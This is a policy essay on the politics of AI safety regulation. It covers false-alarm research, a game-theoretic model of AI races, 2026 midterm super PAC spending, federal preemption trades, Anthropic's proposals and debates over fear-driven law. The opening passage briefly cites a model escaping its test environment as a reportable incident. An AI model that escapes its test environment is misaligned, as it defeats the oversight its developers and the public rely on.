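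Advocates do not have to choose between the two messages if both lead to the same rule. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for a settlement in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about loss of control could both support a duty to report serious incidents, which would cover a chatbot that encouraged self-harm as well as a model that escaped its test environment. Stix and Maas warn that policymakers treat a divided community as a set of interest groups. As a favourable example, they cite the scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s, whose agreement on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

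### What false alarms do to credibility

People may ignore a warning if nothing happened after the last one. Researchers have mostly studied this with weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and everyone soon learns which were right.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

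Studies of hurricanes are more reassuring. In the summer of 1996 South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast before Hurricane Bertha and again before Hurricane Fran, and both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. The difference may be that people can see a hurricane is real even when it misses them.

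In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested a remedy for the effects of false alarms. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but telling participants the probability of frost made them more likely to follow the advice and better at deciding.

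Unlike these, warnings about AI catastrophe seldom have a date, so nobody can say when one has failed. That also gives listeners no reason to start believing them. The nearest thing to a false alarm came in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since, although much of what OpenAI feared, such as automated spam and impersonation, did arrive with later models. The weather research gives advocates some reason to attach probabilities and time frames to their warnings, and to distinguish what a model has done from what a later one might do. Even then, if a rule prevented a disaster, the warning would look mistaken.

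### Preparing for an incident

Kingdon's account of policy windows supports patience. A window may close within months, which is too little time to design an agency but enough to pass an existing bill, as Congress did after thalidomide. On this view, advocates should use the years without a major incident to draft laws, train evaluators and find sponsors in both parties.

Events other than disasters can open the window for policy. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in the United States in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, far more than chance would produce in samples of that size, and the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues could not rule out causes other than ChatGPT, but no AI accident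 explains the change.

In the same survey, 72% of the officials supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, and 80% wanted stricter data privacy. But 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Officials who want rules without knowing which to choose will probably adopt whatever draft is available.

The Patriot Act shows that a shock helps people who have a draft ready, whether or not the draft fits the problem. President George W. Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It included powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years, and the government later relied on one section of it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a government oversight board could not find a single case in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

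A shock can also lead a government to restrict the wrong thing. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that coal replaced much of the lost power, and that most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution.

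Fear does not always lead to restriction. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Congress created a space agency and paid to train more scientists. If the first large AI disaster were a cyberattack by a hostile state, many politicians would probably call for more powerful American AI.

### Why a limited disaster might not end a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to frighten AI developers but not to end civilisation, would not make the developers themselves slow down. Some people expect that it would.

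Two developers are racing to deploy a system that could do any intellectual work a person can. With probability *π* the system is safe, and whoever deploys first wins a prize worth *V*. With probability 1 − *π* it goes wrong and costs each of them *D*, including the one that held back. Deploying costs *I*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

- for going first, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
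- for going second, −(1 − *π*)*D*

The term for catastrophe is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first cancels *D* and leaves *πV* − *I*. However bad the catastrophe would be, it gives neither developer a reason to let the other go first.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each developer 200, and the system has an even chance of being safe. Going first then has an expected loss of 60 (first row of the table), so a developer with no rival would not deploy. But going second has an expected loss of 100, so both race. Tan calls the range of cases like this the "suicide region". The other rows change one assumption at a time.

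| Case | Going first | Going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −60 | −100 | +40 |
| Catastrophe costs 400 instead of 200 | −160 | −200 | +40 |
| Chance of a safe system is 25% instead of 50% | −135 | −150 | +15 |
| The developer at fault must also pay 100 | −110 | −100 | −10 |
| The loser gets 45% of the prize | −82.5 | −77.5 | −5 |

A limited disaster could convince developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, which changes nothing (second row). It could also convince them that safety is harder to achieve, which weakens the incentive to race without removing it (third row). In this example, they would stop racing only if they put the chance of success below 10%.

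Fear of catastrophe can speed up the AI race, because the more a developer fears it and trusts its own system over its rival's, the more reason it has to go first. If a developer thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has 40%, the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 60, because in its view going first also lowers the chance of catastrophe. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 400, the advantage rises to 80.

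The result depends on the assumption that a developer that waits can't reduce the chance that the other will deploy. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first may avoid war altogether, so the more destructive the war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. Tan also discusses a rival model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which looks at the choice before a race has begun. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first.

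Companies also show more restraint than the model predicts. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November to January and now waits 14 days before a new model may work on improving its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the law should make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's willingness to wait longer if its rivals must also wait is still much as the model implies.

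The last two rows of the table show that the race ends if the developer at fault is liable or if the loser gets a share of the prize. Neither is likely without a government to enforce it, and governments may be more willing to do that after a disaster. Tan's argument is therefore a reason to have the law drafted by then, since developers would not stop racing on their own.

### Using the majority that exists

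Support for testing and disclosure is already high in both parties, so a legislator can vote for them without waiting for public fear to grow. States are the obvious place to start, since legislators there introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*.

The 2026 campaign provides the first good evidence of how much this majority matters in an election. AI companies and their critics funded super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from opponents of strict rules and $44.4 million from supporters.

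| Network | Main backers | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists; OpenAI's president | Lost the three competitive races it picked |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees; teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
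| Tomorrow Together | Led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the effect of the money is hard to isolate, as Gage warns. The best-funded contest had the opposite result. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from campaign finance records that the two largest networks spent $21.3 million for and against him.

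The races the industry largely avoided are more informative. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. Groups with tens of millions of dollars normally spend on the races that decide control of Congress. One likely reason these groups held back is that their managers thought AI money would hurt the candidates it supported.

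The main drawback of an electoral strategy is partisan sorting, in which an issue becomes identified with one party. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. That gives voters a clear choice, which they lacked in 2026, but it also signals to Republicans that AI rules are the other side's cause. The backlash still has leaders on both sides, and *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) cites the left-wing senator and the former Trump strategist as examples. Public First backed candidates from both parties for this reason, but most of its Republicans lost.

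Most bills would need Republican votes even if Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. Hashim, writing on the morning after the election, thought that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, or 11 and 29 more than the Democrats would have.

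Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because some of his advisers may lose influence after the defeat and AI companies are softening their opposition. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects a veto, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who disagrees and thinks Republicans have seen how inaction hurt them. Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) note in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many types of Democrat won, with little consensus about what to do.

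Safety advocates probably have little time. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who want AI policy to prepare for the months just after the midterms, before the next primaries end the opportunity. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party can't wait until 2028.

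### The price of a federal law

Any federal bill has to settle whether to preempt state laws. Companies want one set of rules, and many Republicans will not vote for a bill without preemption. For safety advocates, accepting preemption could mean gaining a national testing law but giving up regulation by the states, where the majority that agrees with them has had the most effect.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried such a trade in June 2026. Their draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little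 about advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with more duties for larger developers.

Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues against such trades. Democrats would want exceptions for issues like child safety, and each exception would lose Republican votes. Safety advocates who made a separate deal would also lose the trust of the unions, parents and consumer groups whose help they will need in later fights. The counterargument is that state laws have limits, since a company can train a model in one state and sell it in all of them.

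### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

On 30 November Amodei set out principles for a federal law in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a leading model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its release or further training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The law would also limit the use of new models to build better ones, and the pace of the whole industry. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

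David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report the reasoning in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Tests and audits are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb but a firm with many small custom models cannot. A $10 million audit is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $20 million.

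The objection is economically sound, but it applies less to a rule with a size threshold. The FRONTIER Act has one, and Amodei's principles concern the most advanced models. A company seeking only its own advantage would not ask for a waiting period that binds the leaders most. However, safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, which a size threshold could exempt.

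Anthropic's earlier conduct strengthens the charge. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises the terms. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Companies could pay their own evaluators, and the law would override some state laws.

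In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent a stronger law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that its ideas about pace were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a first draft tells legislators what a company is willing to settle for. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, and six weeks after the leak Amodei wrote an essay asking for broader powers to block models. This sequence suggests that advocates who scrutinize draft bills can matter as much as those who warn about AI's risks.

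### Whether law should follow this demand

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that governments should not take their lead from public fear. People with strong feelings about an outcome tend to ignore how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. Something similar may happen with AI, since the Germans who rated AI scenarios judged a scenario much the same whether or not they expected it to come true.

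Sunstein also argues that fear of a technology hides the risks of restricting it. Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, people will die because of a delay, and nobody will be able to identify them. Sunstein would leave such trade-offs largely to expert agencies that compare costs with benefits.

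Slovic drew the opposite conclusion from the same psychology. He accepted that the public often gets the facts wrong, but thought its idea of risk was richer than the experts' because it includes whether people consented to a danger and whether those who bear it also get the benefits. Counting deaths also requires value judgements. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per miner, and no expert can say which measure is correct. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book, Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argued that Sunstein mistook people's values for errors, and that handing decisions to experts would remove those values from politics. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that values also distort people's beliefs about facts, and that a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their factual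 errors.

On AI, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Cost–benefit analysis needs probabilities, and experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe differ enormously. Sunstein made an exception for catastrophic outcomes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thought governments could reasonably guard against these first, provided they counted the cost. Slovic's point about consent also applies especially strongly to AI, because in Tan's model everyone is harmed if a gamble fails but only the winner gains if it succeeds.

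Polls are a better guide to the public's values than to technical policy. The public's answers on whether a few companies may impose a risk on everyone, and whether outsiders should be able to check their work, hold up after people hear the objections. But most people have never considered which tests would detect a dangerous model or how long a waiting period should last. Support for bans and slowdowns falls when pollsters offer a milder alternative, so legislators have less reason to treat those results as an instruction. Following public opinion in this way would mean passing the testing law now and leaving its technical standards to an agency that can revise them. The government would then also have something better than a hurried draft if an incident occurred.
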